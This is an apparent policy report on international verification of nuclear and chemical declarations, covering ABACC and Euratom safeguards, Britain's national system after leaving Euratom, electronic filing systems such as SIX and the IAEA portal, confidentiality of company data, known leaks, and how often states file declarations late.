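Argentina and Brazil were long-standing rivals, and both had developed uranium enrichment without opening all their plants to the IAEA. In July 1991, when neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created ABACC to check that both did so. That December, they and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA. It took effect in March 1994 and added IAEA safeguards in both countries.

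The two governments share control of ABACC equally. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a governing commission with two members from each country and a secretariat with six officers from each. The secretary and deputy secretary swap roles every year.

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Each country nominates people who work in its own nuclear industry, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions rather than employing them full-time. At the end of 2024 ABACC had 47 Argentine and 53 Brazilian inspectors, and it had used 28 of the Argentines and 27 of the Brazilians that year.

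Suppose a Brazilian fuel factory is about to take stock of its uranium. The Brazilian authority has already sent the factory's accounts to ABACC. ABACC's secretariat sends Argentine inspectors, who compare the factory's records with those accounts, measure some of the uranium and may take samples. If IAEA inspectors come too, the ABACC inspectors coordinate the joint visit. ABACC and the IAEA then evaluate the results separately.

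ABACC carried out 112 inspections in 2024, 17 of them unannounced, and made another 61 visits to check the design of plants. It spent 387 inspector-days in Brazil and 156 in Argentina. The Brazilian figure was unusually high because the Angra 2 power station was moving spent fuel into dry storage, which required inspectors on site almost continuously from April to September. For 2025, ABACC counted 119 inspections and 75 facilities under safeguards.

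Argentina and Brazil each have a strong reason to inspect the other carefully, because each would be among those most threatened by a secret weapons programme next door. But an inspector who works in the Argentine nuclear industry might hesitate to cause trouble at a Brazilian plant if Brazilians will soon be inspecting plants in Argentina. ABACC thinks that employing people from the industry makes inspections more effective, because they know how such plants work. But they are less independent of the industry than full-time inspectors would be.

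### Compared with a national authority

| | National system (Britain) | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives operators' accounts first | national regulator | European Commission | Argentine or Brazilian authority, which passes them to ABACC |
| Who inspects before or alongside the IAEA | the state's own inspectors | the Commission's inspectors | inspectors from the other country |
| Whom a cheating government would have to deceive | the IAEA | the Commission and the IAEA | the other country's inspectors and the IAEA |
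| Size or cost | about £9.5 million a year (2018 forecast) | about €35 million a year (2018 estimate, including Britain) | 12 officers, 11 support staff and about 100 part-time inspectors |

A regional body is most useful against one government cheating alone and offers much less protection if its members cheat together. Collusion would be hard to arrange among 27 EU states, but Argentina and Brazil would need only each other's agreement. The IAEA's presence is therefore more important in the ABACC system than in the EU's, even though ABACC's inspectors probably have the stronger motive to catch a neighbour cheating.

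### How far should the IAEA rely on a regional body?

With a regional body in place, two sets of inspectors can check the same plant. To limit duplication, ABACC and the IAEA share seals, measuring instruments and surveillance systems, and use the same software to audit plant records. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil. Coordination also takes work, and the two agencies held 28 technical meetings that year.

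Few people object to sharing cameras. The disagreement is over whether the IAEA can accept a regional body's findings in place of its own.

Supporters of more IAEA reliance on Euratom can point to the rule in INFCIRC/153 against unnecessary duplication. Euratom's inspectors, unlike a national authority's, do not work for the government whose plants they visit. BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), the British government's assessment of the costs of leaving Euratom, also describes Euratom's inspections and reporting requirements as more intensive than IAEA standards. If Commission inspectors have just measured a drum of uranium, a second measurement takes up the operator's time and may add little.

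The argument for caution starts with the IAEA's duty to reach its own conclusions. Cooley and Moran argue in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that the IAEA has to assume a state authority would be complicit if the state diverted material. They also stress that the IAEA must not discriminate between states. If it accepted Euratom's results without checking them, other countries with good national systems could ask for the same treatment.

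Cooley and Moran, who wrote in or after 2016 at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, support joint work within these limits. They report that joint inspections, equipment and training with Euratom had already saved resources for the IAEA. However, the IAEA has to independently authenticate and calibrate another body's equipment before using it. When they wrote, the IAEA had not worked out how to use state or regional inspection records to save effort without weakening its safeguards.

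Joint inspections also limit how much the IAEA can learn from a regional body. When the two bodies inspect together, they should reach the same findings, so the regional report adds almost nothing. Separate regional inspections could give the IAEA new evidence, especially if they were more detailed, but the operator would then have to host two visits. Cooley and Moran think an authority's inspection is most valuable when it happens before the data goes to the IAEA.

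ABACC's experience with uranium sampling shows how cautious the IAEA can be. ABACC developed a new way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, and laboratories in several countries and at the IAEA helped validate it. ABACC first used the method in an inspection in 2024, while it was still working with the IAEA on approval for the agency's routine use.

The argument about complicity is much weaker for Euratom than for a national authority, because no single government runs Euratom. The IAEA could reasonably measure fewer items at a plant that Commission inspectors have recently checked. But it still needs to choose and measure some items itself, because otherwise it could not tell whether Euratom's work had become careless or its members had agreed to hide something.

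### Britain replaces Euratom with a national system

Britain left the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's safeguards continued there until 11pm on 31 December. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security, then took over safeguards. It had been preparing since 2017, and Britain had signed new agreements with the IAEA in June 2018.

The government chose to match Euratom's standards, although a system that met only the IAEA's requirements would have been cheaper. It feared that other countries would see lower standards as a weaker commitment to non-proliferation.

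In 2018 BEIS forecast the following costs:

| Item | Forecast |
|---|---|
| ONR's preparations, April 2017 to December 2020 | about £28 million in total |
| ONR's running costs | £8.6 million to £10.5 million a year |
| Britain's previous share of Euratom's safeguards costs | £3.3 million to £4.9 million a year |
| Euratom's spending on safeguards in Britain | about £8.1 million a year |

On the central estimates, Britain would pay £9.5 million a year instead of £4 million. About three quarters of the increase would come from losing a subsidy, since Euratom spent roughly twice as much on safeguards in Britain as Britain contributed. The remaining £1.4 million is the extra cost of running a separate system, including the cost of some new requirements that Euratom did not impose. Leaving a regional body would be cheaper for a country that paid in more than it got back.

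A later forecast, in BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020), put ONR's safeguards costs higher, at £123 million for the ten years from April 2022, including inflation and a 20% allowance for over-optimistic estimates. Since 1 April 2022 ONR has recovered most of these costs from operators. BEIS expected the largest bill, £59 million, to go to Sellafield, which the government owns. It also warned that fees could discourage new operators from telling ONR that they hold nuclear material.

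Companies seem to have paid more than expected to adapt. In 2018 BEIS forecast additional costs equivalent to about £0.7 million to £1.1 million for the whole industry over the first two and a half years. In DESNZ's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023), most organisations that gave a figure for their actual costs put them at £400,000 to £900,000 each. Some may have included ONR's fees, which the forecast left out, so the figures are not fully comparable.

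The IAEA continued to draw safeguards conclusions for Britain in 2021 and 2022, and the energy department judged the new system broadly successful. But the department had little evidence on whether the system matched Euratom. In a questionnaire, 55% of respondents called it "moderately successful" at matching Euratom and 33% "very successful". Those percentages are consistent with only nine organisations responding, and one of the respondents was ONR itself.

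The new rules also had practical faults. They required only seven days' notice of some exports, which was too short for Britain to meet its own obligations. DESNZ recommended 15 days instead. Operators complained about the work involved in the new accountancy and control plan, and some thought ONR's demands were disproportionate. TSO published the draft amendments in April 2026 as *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*.

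ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes a working system. ONR carried out 20 inspections in 2025, found compliance gaps in two, and sent the IAEA more than a thousand accounting reports. ONR can also combine some safeguards inspections with its safety and security inspections, an advantage Euratom lacked. But the figures in its reports to the IAEA do not always match the records at British sites. ONR attributes the differences to converting domestic reports into the IAEA's format.

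Britain's main loss from leaving Euratom was independent inspection. Euratom's safeguards had covered around 100 British facilities. Because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA chooses which eligible civil facilities to inspect there, and in 2025 it made 31 inspections at four facilities on two sites. Most civil nuclear sites in Britain now receive routine safeguards inspections only from the government's regulator. A country without nuclear weapons would lose less by leaving a regional body, because the IAEA would still have to apply safeguards to all its nuclear material.

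## Through which electronic systems does the data travel?

Companies send their declarations to a national authority, which turns their figures into a national declaration and sends it to the international body. Each step normally has its own software, and errors can enter when the authority converts the companies' figures. ONR, for example, attributes the differences between its reports to the IAEA and the records at British sites to format conversion.

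### From the company to its government

American companies can file their chemical declarations online through the Web-Data Entry System for Industry (Web-DESI). As of June 2026, the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still let them file by fax, post or courier instead. BIS can also, for any reason, order a company that files online to resubmit all or part of a filing in writing.

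To get access, a company sends BIS a separate letter for each site, on its own letterhead, listing the people who will use the system. A certifying official, who is the owner, the operator or a senior manager, confirms that these people may act for the company. Each site has a US Code Number that identifies it and a password that its users share. Each user also has a personal account, and BIS gives out the user name and password for it by telephone.

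The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Web-DESI account instructions* describe three levels of access. Some users can only view declarations, others can also edit them, and a third group can edit and submit them. The Ohio factory in the earlier example could have a chemist enter the quantities and the plant manager submit them. A consultant can also file for a company, with a separate letter for each site. The company is still responsible for the filing, as if its certifying official had signed it on paper.

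Users can start a new declaration by copying an old one, which saves time at a plant where little changes from year to year but also makes it easy to repeat an old mistake.

Britain's authority runs a similar database for all declaring organisations. The CWC UK National Authority's user guide, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), explains that a blank declaration appears in the site's online account when a new round begins. If the site has declared before, the system fills in the site and plant details and the previous year's suppliers and customers. The user then updates these lists and adds the chemicals. Some sites have a hundred or more suppliers and customers.

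Each site has a main contact, who completes the declaration, and a legal contact, such as the company secretary. Both receive the deadline by email. A colleague with an account can take over if the main contact is away.

The British system checks that every mandatory field is filled in and that the quantities add up, and it will not accept a declaration until the user has corrected any errors. Officials can't see drafts, but they review every submitted declaration and may send it back for changes. A company that later finds a mistake has to ask the authority to reopen the declaration, which gives officials a chance to ask why a figure is changing. In Web-DESI, users can amend earlier declarations themselves.

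### Preparing the declaration for the OPCW

The OPCW released its Electronic Declaration Tool for National Authorities (EDNA) in November 2008, according to its *New Version of the Electronic Declaration Tool for National Authorities* (2009). A second version followed at the end of 2009. The OPCW explains in a flyer that an authority can keep a list of its facilities in EDNA and select the ones it has to declare each year. The software includes the *Handbook on Chemicals* and warns users about possible problems with the data.

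EDNA can also add up the figures from Schedule 2 and 3 facilities to help produce the aggregate national data, but an authority still has to add the figures for small producers and traders itself.

The Electronic Declaration Information System (EDIS) replaced EDNA in February 2020. The OPCW (2021) reported that it kept all of EDNA's features and added support for distributed use, which should help governments that split the work among several offices. States were slow to switch:

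| Past activities in | States using EDNA | States using EDIS | States using their own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 56 | not yet available | not given |
| 2019 | 38 | 5 | not given |
| 2020 | 29 | 20 | 5 |

The 2017 figure comes from the OPCW (2019) and the 2020 figures from the OPCW (2022). In 2021, a year after the OPCW stopped giving training on the old software, more states were therefore still using it than the new software.

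These numbers describe how states prepared their declarations, not how they delivered them. An authority can prepare a file in EDIS and send it to The Hague on a disc, or scan a paper form and send the image over a secure connection. In the second case, the OPCW receives the form quickly but may have to type in the figures.

### Sending the declaration to The Hague

States traditionally sent classified declarations by diplomatic pouch, which could cause delays. Since 2014 they have also been able to use the OPCW's Secure Information Exchange (SIX). According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025), each state may name up to four users, who sign in with a password and a code that they receive separately.

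SIX protects files with pairs of cryptographic keys. Each user has a public key, which others can use to encrypt a file, and a private key, which the user needs to open it. An authority encrypts its declaration with the OPCW's public key, so only the OPCW can read it. The authority also signs the file digitally with its own private key, so the OPCW can check who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. Each state generates its own keys and must keep the private ones secret.

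Since May 2025 the OPCW has been able to use SIX to send documents up to its highest classification, "OPCW Highly Protected", to registered states. States can send documents at any level and choose the classification themselves. SIX may carry only information related to verification, such as declarations, inspection reports and letters about transfer discrepancies. Users have to keep classified information out of the email that goes with a file, because SIX does not encrypt the email.

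Suppose an authority files its declaration on 30 March, the day before the deadline:

1. It uploads the encrypted file, and SIX confirms on screen that the upload has worked.
2. SIX emails the OPCW that a file is waiting.
3. When the OPCW downloads the file, SIX emails the authority.
4. OPCW staff decrypt the file, then write to the authority to confirm that they could open it. The state's permanent representative to the OPCW gets a copy.

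The OPCW treats the file as received when the authority first transmits it successfully, so the authority can meet the deadline even if nobody opens the file until afterwards. The authority normally doesn't have to send a signed paper original.

If the authority finds an error in a file it has sent, it must amend the file or send it again in full, and explain how the new version relates to the original. It can also recall a file sent by mistake, but must tell the OPCW why.

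### How many states use SIX?

The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counted 126 active users of the Secure Information Exchange (SIX) system, from 67 states, on 31 May 2025. By then, 43 states had used SIX to declare their 2024 activities. The latest figures are in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), and those for the 2023 declarations come from the OPCW (2025).

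| | Declarations for 2023 | Declarations for 2024 | Declarations for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that filed through SIX | 41 | 43 by 31 May 2025 | 42 by 21 April 2026 |
| States registered | 66 | 67 | 69 |
| Active users | 126 | 126 | 137 |

Only about a third of the treaty's 193 members have registered for SIX, although many of the others have little or nothing to declare. As of 31 May 2025, 24 of the 67 registered states had not used it for their latest declaration.

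According to the OPCW, 58.3% of the declarations it had received by 21 April 2026 came through SIX, up from 51.9% at the end of April 2025. More than half of that increase came from a fall in the total number of declarations, from 77 to 72. The number sent through SIX rose only from 40 to 42.

The 2026 percentage may also be too high. The OPCW (2026) counted the same total of 72 on the deadline three weeks earlier, so the percentage may leave out states that filed in April. States that file late seem to use SIX less. By 31 May 2025, 93 states had filed for 2024, including those with nothing to declare, and 43 of them (46%) had used SIX.

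Growth in the use of SIX is clearer for documents that the OPCW sends to states. In 2025 the OPCW used it to send letters about transfer discrepancies to 44 states and redacted declarations to 35, but only two states received its detailed annual report on verification this way. Eleven of the laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW also use SIX.

### How nuclear reports reach Vienna

Nuclear accounting reports follow a stricter format because the IAEA has to process individual batches of material. The format is set out in Code 10, part of the subsidiary arrangements between a state and the agency. Each entry has set fields for the material balance area, the date, the batch, the type of material and its weight, and short codes describe what happened. For example, "LN" stands for nuclear loss, such as uranium used up in a reactor, and "NP" for nuclear production, such as plutonium made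 there. A correction gives the number of the earlier report and entry it replaces, so the IAEA can trace every version of a figure.

States can check their reports with IAEA software before sending them. The software can detect a missing field, an invalid code or a closing inventory that does not match the changes during the year.

Additional Protocol declarations contain more text because they describe buildings, research projects and future plans. The IAEA offers a separate program for them, Protocol Reporter, which arranges the entries by article of the protocol. Authorities can request this software and the accounting forms online or by email, according to the IAEA's *Forms and Templates* page.

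States can send their reports through the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that the IAEA launched in 2017. The IAEA (2017) expected the portal to save states time and effort. States had previously used post, fax, email and various secure channels of their own, which *How The State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel* (2021), by Murray, Crawford and other IAEA staff, calls a confusing array of options.

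According to the IAEA, the portal is open to staff of a country's permanent mission to the agency and to the people responsible for the country's safeguards information. A power company without that responsibility cannot register and file for itself, so the state stays in control of what the agency receives.

It is harder to tell how many states file through the portal. The *State Declarations Portal* course page says the IAEA worked closely with more than 100 member states and international organisations to develop it, but some of these partners may still report in other ways. If most of them do use the portal, it has spread further than SIX, although it is three years younger.

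### Data that comes straight from the plant

The IAEA also receives data that no national authority has compiled. Cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors at some nuclear plants send their readings directly to the agency, which calls this remote data transmission. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA approved its routine use at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

For example, at a spent fuel pool with a camera above it, the state's accounting report gives the number of fuel assemblies and the amount of plutonium in them. The camera shows whether anyone has moved an assembly since the last inspection. Remote transmission lets an inspector view the pictures in Vienna instead of travelling to the plant to collect them, and find out much sooner if the camera has stopped working.

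The state still has some control, because the IAEA needs its cooperation to install and connect the equipment. But the state does not write the data, so instrument readings are better evidence than a declaration if the government is under suspicion. The readings cover very little, though. A camera above a fuel pool can't show what is in the next building or measure how much plutonium is in an assembly.

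The OPCW has no comparable flow of data from ordinary chemical plants, and relies on declarations and visits. A compute registry could use either approach. Data center owners could report how much computing they do, or a meter could send readings of the site's electricity use directly to the inspectors. The readings would be harder for a government office to falsify, but they would not show what the computers were doing.

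### What a fixed format can and cannot check

Fixed formats are most useful for comparing records from different countries. Suppose an exporting state declares "phosphorus trichloride" and the importing state declares "phosphorus chloride". A person who knows some chemistry would probably guess that both names refer to the same chemical, but a computer might not. If both states also enter the chemical's registry number, 7719-12-2, the OPCW can match the two records automatically and compare the quantities. Serial numbers could make the same matching possible for shipments of AI chips.

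The electronic system cannot verify that the declared figures are true. If a plant made 60 tonnes of a chemical, its manager could enter 40 and leave out the customer who bought the other 20, and the form would still be complete and the quantities would add up. Encryption would not reveal the false figure, and a digital signature would prove only who sent it.

Honest mistakes can pass the checks as well. The OPCW reported that declaration errors led its inspectors to visit three OCPFs in 2024 that were not subject to inspection. A program can check that a plant's product group is on the list of permitted codes, but it cannot detect that the plant only mixes ingredients it has bought.

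Software is also limited to the questions that the treaty asks, so no program can make up for the missing figures on stocks.

### Old software, paper and security

The OPCW has struggled to keep its software up to date. It tentatively planned to release a new version of EDIS in 2024 but did not, partly because it had other priorities and partly because too few states wanted new features. It is also rebuilding the database it uses to store and process industry declarations. At the end of 2024 the work was about 40% complete, and the OPCW expected to finish at the end of 2026. A new system for analysing the data was about 60% complete when the OPCW paused the project, again because of other priorities.

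Demand for new features may be low because states are satisfied with EDIS. It may also be low because many authorities file once a year, have only one or two people for the job, and see little benefit in learning a new program. The second explanation better fits how slowly authorities gave up EDNA.

Small offices are also vulnerable when staff leave. The 69 states registered for SIX have an average of two users each, half the maximum. Each user has a personal key, so a colleague cannot simply take over the account. If the only user in an office leaves, the state has to register someone else, create new keys and send the OPCW the public one. If a key expires, the OPCW stops sending that user documents until it receives a replacement. In its courses for national authorities, the OPCW teaches new staff to use SIX. The IAEA's online course on its own portal takes four to eight hours but is available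 only in English.

Even an office that wants new software can have trouble with it. Ghana's safeguards authority had some difficulties with the IAEA's portal at first but later found it more convenient than the old methods.

Paper remains in use because SIX is optional, and a state that has registered can go back to delivering its declarations by hand. According to the OPCW, 30 of the 72 declarations it had received by 21 April 2026 arrived outside SIX. Making SIX compulsory would speed up delivery, but it might also give a small authority another reason to file late or not at all.

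The OPCW's last two updates on SIX mention no security breach, but the OPCW itself has been a target. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers that April trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters. Encrypting files on their way to The Hague would not protect them from an attacker who had already broken into the computers at either end.

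Under the terms for SIX, the OPCW is responsible for protecting a declaration once the state has uploaded it. When the OPCW sends a document to a state, the OPCW is responsible for it until the first successful download. The state must then protect the file under both the OPCW's confidentiality rules and its own. Users must report possible security incidents as soon as they can, and the OPCW investigates them. The OPCW does not accept liability for losses that a state suffers from using the system.

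Companies' accounts need protection too, since a stolen Web-DESI password could expose a site's past declarations. BIS requires the user and the company to report a lost or stolen password by telephone immediately and confirm it in writing within two business days. A company must also tell BIS at once when a user leaves. One outdated rule forbids users to record their password "either in writing or electronically", which, read literally, prohibits using a password manager.

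## Who may see company information on its way up?

The Ohio factory in the earlier example makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026, a figure a competitor would like to know. The people who can read it on its way to The Hague include officials at BIS, the State Department and the OPCW, and some members of Congress if they request it. Other governments can find out that the factory makes thiodiglycol, but they do not normally learn how much.

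### What American law protects

Confidential business information is legally protected company data whose release could help competitors. As of April 2026, BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the part of the CWCR on this subject, lists twelve categories, plus other trade secrets. The categories include pricing, research data, plant designs and any result that reveals how much of a chemical a plant makes, which covers the 12 tonnes. Some categories are very broad. Read literally, "any chemical structure" would include the structure of thiodiglycol, which anyone can look up.

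BIS automatically protects every entry on the Schedule 2 forms for quantities and trade, so the factory does not have to mark the figure as confidential. It does not automatically protect the form that identifies the site, or any entry on the form for unlisted organic chemicals, the most common American filing. A company that considers an entry on either form confidential has to point it out in a cover letter and give its reasons.

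Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Section 404 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act exempts confidential business information, so BIS would have to refuse a competitor who asked for the factory's output. However, the government must release information if the national authority, together with the interagency group, decides in a particular case that release is in the national interest.

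The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* volume, which contains section 404, also sets out the company's rights. The company normally gets 30 days' notice and can object at a hearing. It learns the outcome at least 10 days before the release. The government can skip the notice if national security or law enforcement requires it. A company would find it hard to predict when the national-interest exception might apply, because section 404 does not define the national interest.

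Two other groups can see the figure without any finding about the national interest:

- **Congress.** The chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request the information in writing, and the government has to provide it. The committee may not pass it on unless the law requires or authorises this.
- **Law enforcement.** The government must give the information to other federal agencies to enforce the Act "or any other law". An environmental regulator could therefore use a chemical declaration as evidence against the company that filed it.

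Some countries limited this second use more strictly. As of 2000, German authorities could use the data only for the purpose they had received it for, according to Tanzman and Kellman. Britain allowed disclosure for any criminal investigation, for enforcing trade restrictions, and in public emergencies.

A federal employee who knowingly and wilfully leaks protected information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year for a manager who wilfully refuses to file a declaration. In 2000 the maximum for a leak was two years in Britain and ten in South Africa.

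### What happens to the figure in The Hague

The OPCW classifies information at three levels, according to the harm that a leak could do to a company, a state or the treaty (OPCW, 2017).

| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | would be prejudicial | general reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | may be substantial | inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished details of production processes |
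| Highly protected | would be serious | samples, process diagrams, lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

A state chooses the confidentiality level of each document it sends, so annual declarations can fall under any of the three. The United States marks all facility information in its declarations "protected", and anything confidential that inspectors learn at a plant either "protected" or "highly protected". Another country could mark the same kind of information "restricted". If a state sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the OPCW's Director-General gives it a provisional level and consults the state.

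Unclassified information is not public either. According to OPCW (2008), the organisation releases nothing it has received from a member without that member's consent. Its deputy head, Melono (2024), said in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* that it has labelled its unclassified material "OPCW OFFICIAL" since early 2024.

Within the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* restricts the 12-tonne figure to staff who need it for their work. Each job description specifies what the employee may read, and the United States gets 30 days' notice before a new employee receives clearance for American data. As far as possible, staff must store the data in a form that does not directly identify the factory.

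The annex forbids staff to disclose confidential information even after they leave, and sets no end date. But the secrecy agreement each employee signs expires five years after the job ends, and BIS tells American companies that the duty lasts five years. A company that expects to use a process for twenty years could still need it kept secret after the agreement expires.

### What other governments receive

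The treaty entitles members to some of each other's declaration data so that they can be confident others are complying. For Schedule 2 sites, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists what the OPCW must send to any member that asks. For the Ohio factory, the list is as follows.

| Information | OPCW | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Name, owner and address | yes | yes |
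| Main activities, and that it makes thiodiglycol | yes | yes |
| Production capacity | yes | no |
| 12 tonnes made and 3 tonnes exported | yes | no |
| 2 tonnes of another chemical imported from Japan | only as part of the US total | no company figure |

Sites that once made Schedule 2 chemicals for weapons are an exception, because other members can also get the sites' capacity and the quantities made for that purpose.

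In practice members do not have to ask each time, because the OPCW sends out redacted declarations twice a year. A high classification does not stop this, since under OPCW policy no classification level blocks sharing that the treaty requires. If the factory's address were marked "highly protected", other governments would still receive it but would have to handle it more carefully. Under similar rules for a compute registry, every member would learn where a data center was and who owned it, but not how many chips it held.

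National totals may leave a gap in confidentiality, because they can reveal the output of a country's only producer. The confidentiality annex lists annual declarations, which contain these totals, among the data that members routinely receive.

A government that receives OPCW data should protect it at least as well as its own comparable secrets, and must explain its arrangements if the OPCW asks. The company concerned has no say in these arrangements. The OPCW may release a company's confidential data outside the organisation if the company's government agrees, and OPCW policy does not require anyone to ask the company. The OPCW's rules mainly protect states, and companies depend on national law for any further protection.

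### What inspectors may take away

An inspection can reveal much more than a declaration. Factory staff have to tell the US host team which information is confidential, and the team can cover or remove anything the inspectors don't need. Inspectors may not record confidential information unrelated to the treaty, even if they come across it by accident. Photographs, plans and other papers that they need only for that site can stay locked up there.

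The OPCW's definition of information includes dust and chemical residues, because a competitor's laboratory could analyse them. Inspectors may therefore have to clean their equipment, change clothes or leave personal items outside a sensitive area. As a last resort, the plant can keep the equipment. But the government cannot use confidentiality to keep a relevant fact out of the inspectors' preliminary findings.

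### The IAEA shares less with other states

The IAEA treats most of what it learns about a plant as "safeguards confidential". Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 forbids it to give such information to any other state, organisation or person, with a few exceptions. Staff may see what they need for their work. The 35-state Board of Governors may receive specific information needed to carry out the agreement. The agency can publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The Additional Protocol also requires a strict system for protecting commercial and technological secrets, which the Board must approve and periodically review.

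Brazil could not get a German fuel factory's monthly reports, or even its safeguards description, from the IAEA, but under the CWC it could learn a German chemical plant's name, address and Schedule 2 chemicals. The difference probably reflects who judges compliance. The IAEA draws its own conclusion about each state every year, whereas CWC members can question each other directly and demand inspections of each other, so they need some data of their own.

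The IAEA's stricter rule matters less once a state is in serious dispute with the agency. The IAEA's reports on Iran to its Board of Governors have given detailed figures for individual enrichment plants. These reports are officially restricted, but news agencies have regularly obtained them soon after the IAEA sent them to governments.

### Known breaches and disputes

The best-documented breach at the OPCW involved a war investigation. In April 2018 the organisation sent a team to Syria to investigate an alleged chemical attack in Douma. In May 2019 a group critical of the investigation published on its website an internal engineering assessment that disagreed with the team's conclusions. The Director-General ordered an inquiry by outside investigators under his deputy, and they interviewed 29 people.

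According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. One had given university professors a USB drive with "highly protected" material and exchanged emails with them through a private account. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it. The other had kept discussing confidential details with OPCW staff after he left. Both refused to cooperate with the inquiry, which did not find enough evidence that either had sent the document to the website. The OPCW introduced compulsory training for all staff and a yearly declaration that they understand the rules.

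Supporters of the two men see them as whistleblowers whom the OPCW punished for questioning its findings. One of the men, Brendan Whelan, challenged his censure before a tribunal of the International Labour Organization. Al-Bab (2026), which rejects claims that rebels staged the attack, reported that the judges found the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000. That ruling concerns how the OPCW reached its decision and does not establish that he followed the confidentiality rules.

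The case is weak evidence about the safety of industrial declarations, because it arose from a bitter disagreement over Syria and did not involve a company's data. It does show that an employee with access and a strong motive can take "highly protected" files out of the building. Someone selling trade secrets could also carry them out on a USB drive.

A company would have little recourse after such a leak. Under the treaty, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. The Director-General can discipline the employee and, in serious cases, waive the employee's immunity from prosecution. Section 404's penalties also apply to OPCW staff, but an American court would probably need that waiver before it could impose them. A special commission handles disputes about breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW, so a company would have to persuade its government to take up the case. The commission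 has no publicly known case about a company's declaration, though it practised on a mock one at its annual meeting in May 2024, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

In November 2012, hackers published contact details for more than a hundred experts. The IAEA confirmed that the details came from one of its old servers but said it did not believe safeguards information had been stolen. Iran has also accused the agency of exposing the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. No public evidence settles that accusation.

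The small number of known leaks could mean that the rules work or that leaks go unnoticed. A company that loses a contract to a better-informed competitor may never find out how the competitor got its information.

### Does the national layer protect companies?

The argument against a national layer is that it creates another set of files and more people who can read them. Tanzman and Kellman warn that poor procedures at the collecting agency could lead to accidental leaks, and that a country's open-records law could force the agency to publish trade secrets unless the law exempts them. National authorities also hold more company data than the OPCW does. For example, a thief would learn more about small British traders from the British database, because the OPCW sees only their totals.

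The argument for letting a national authority see company information is that it filters what goes further. It keeps traders' names out of the declaration, chooses the classification, and can object when inspectors ask for something irrelevant. The company can also take the authority to court. A company that reported straight to The Hague would have to rely on an organisation that accepts no liability and a commission it cannot approach directly.

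Reporting through a national authority probably protects companies from competitors and foreign governments if the country has a good secrecy law, but some CWC members have reported no implementing legislation. It does not protect a company from its own government, and in the United States it makes the company's figures available to every federal agency with a law to enforce. Reporting directly to international inspectors might not keep the figures from the government either, because the government would still be responsible for the declarations and have to escort the inspectors.

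### How the chemical industry came to support the treaty

Early in the negotiations, chemical companies feared that inspectors would take trade secrets. In the 1980s the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began advising negotiators on how inspections could work without exposing those secrets. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons. In 1997 the association lobbied the US Senate to ratify the treaty, while opponents still argued that it would open American factories to industrial spies.

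The confidentiality rules helped, but they were not the only reason for the change. Industry had endorsed the idea of a treaty in 1989, three years before negotiators finished the text. By 1997 it also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because from April 2000 members could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members. The association warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports.

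Companies have since shown little sign of wanting to reopen the question. None answered BIS's 2025 request for comments. A company that saw the American declaration forms as a serious threat to its secrets probably would have, although many may have got used to the forms.

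## How often are declarations late, incomplete or inconsistent?

About a quarter of the states that file yearly chemical declarations miss the deadline. When two states declare trade in the same chemical above the reporting threshold, their figures disagree about 70% of the time. Most known causes are innocent, such as a shipment that crosses the border at New Year. The IAEA publishes much less about the punctuality and quality of nuclear reports.

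### Who files on time

According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 66 states with something to declare for 2025 filed by the deadline of 31 March 2026. For 2024, 69 states filed on time and 21 filed late. The paper's table also includes states that chose to report that they had nothing to declare.

| Activities in | Filed on time | Filed in total | Share on time |
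|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 76 | 102 | 75% |
| 2024 | 76 | 101 by 31 March 2026 | 75% |
| 2025 | 72 | late filings not yet counted | not yet known |

Ten states that had been on time for 2024, including Colombia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, had not filed by the deadline for 2025. Some of them may have had nothing to declare. Seven states that had been late for 2024, including Belgium and Oman, were on time for 2025, so the number on time fell only from 69 to 66.

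The date of the count also affects the result. At the end of May 2025, the OPCW calculated that 83% of states with declarable activities had filed at least part of their 2024 declaration on time. Seven more states filed later, which lowers the share to 77%. The OPCW uses the end of May as the cut-off for its long-term trend charts, so they probably overstate punctuality.

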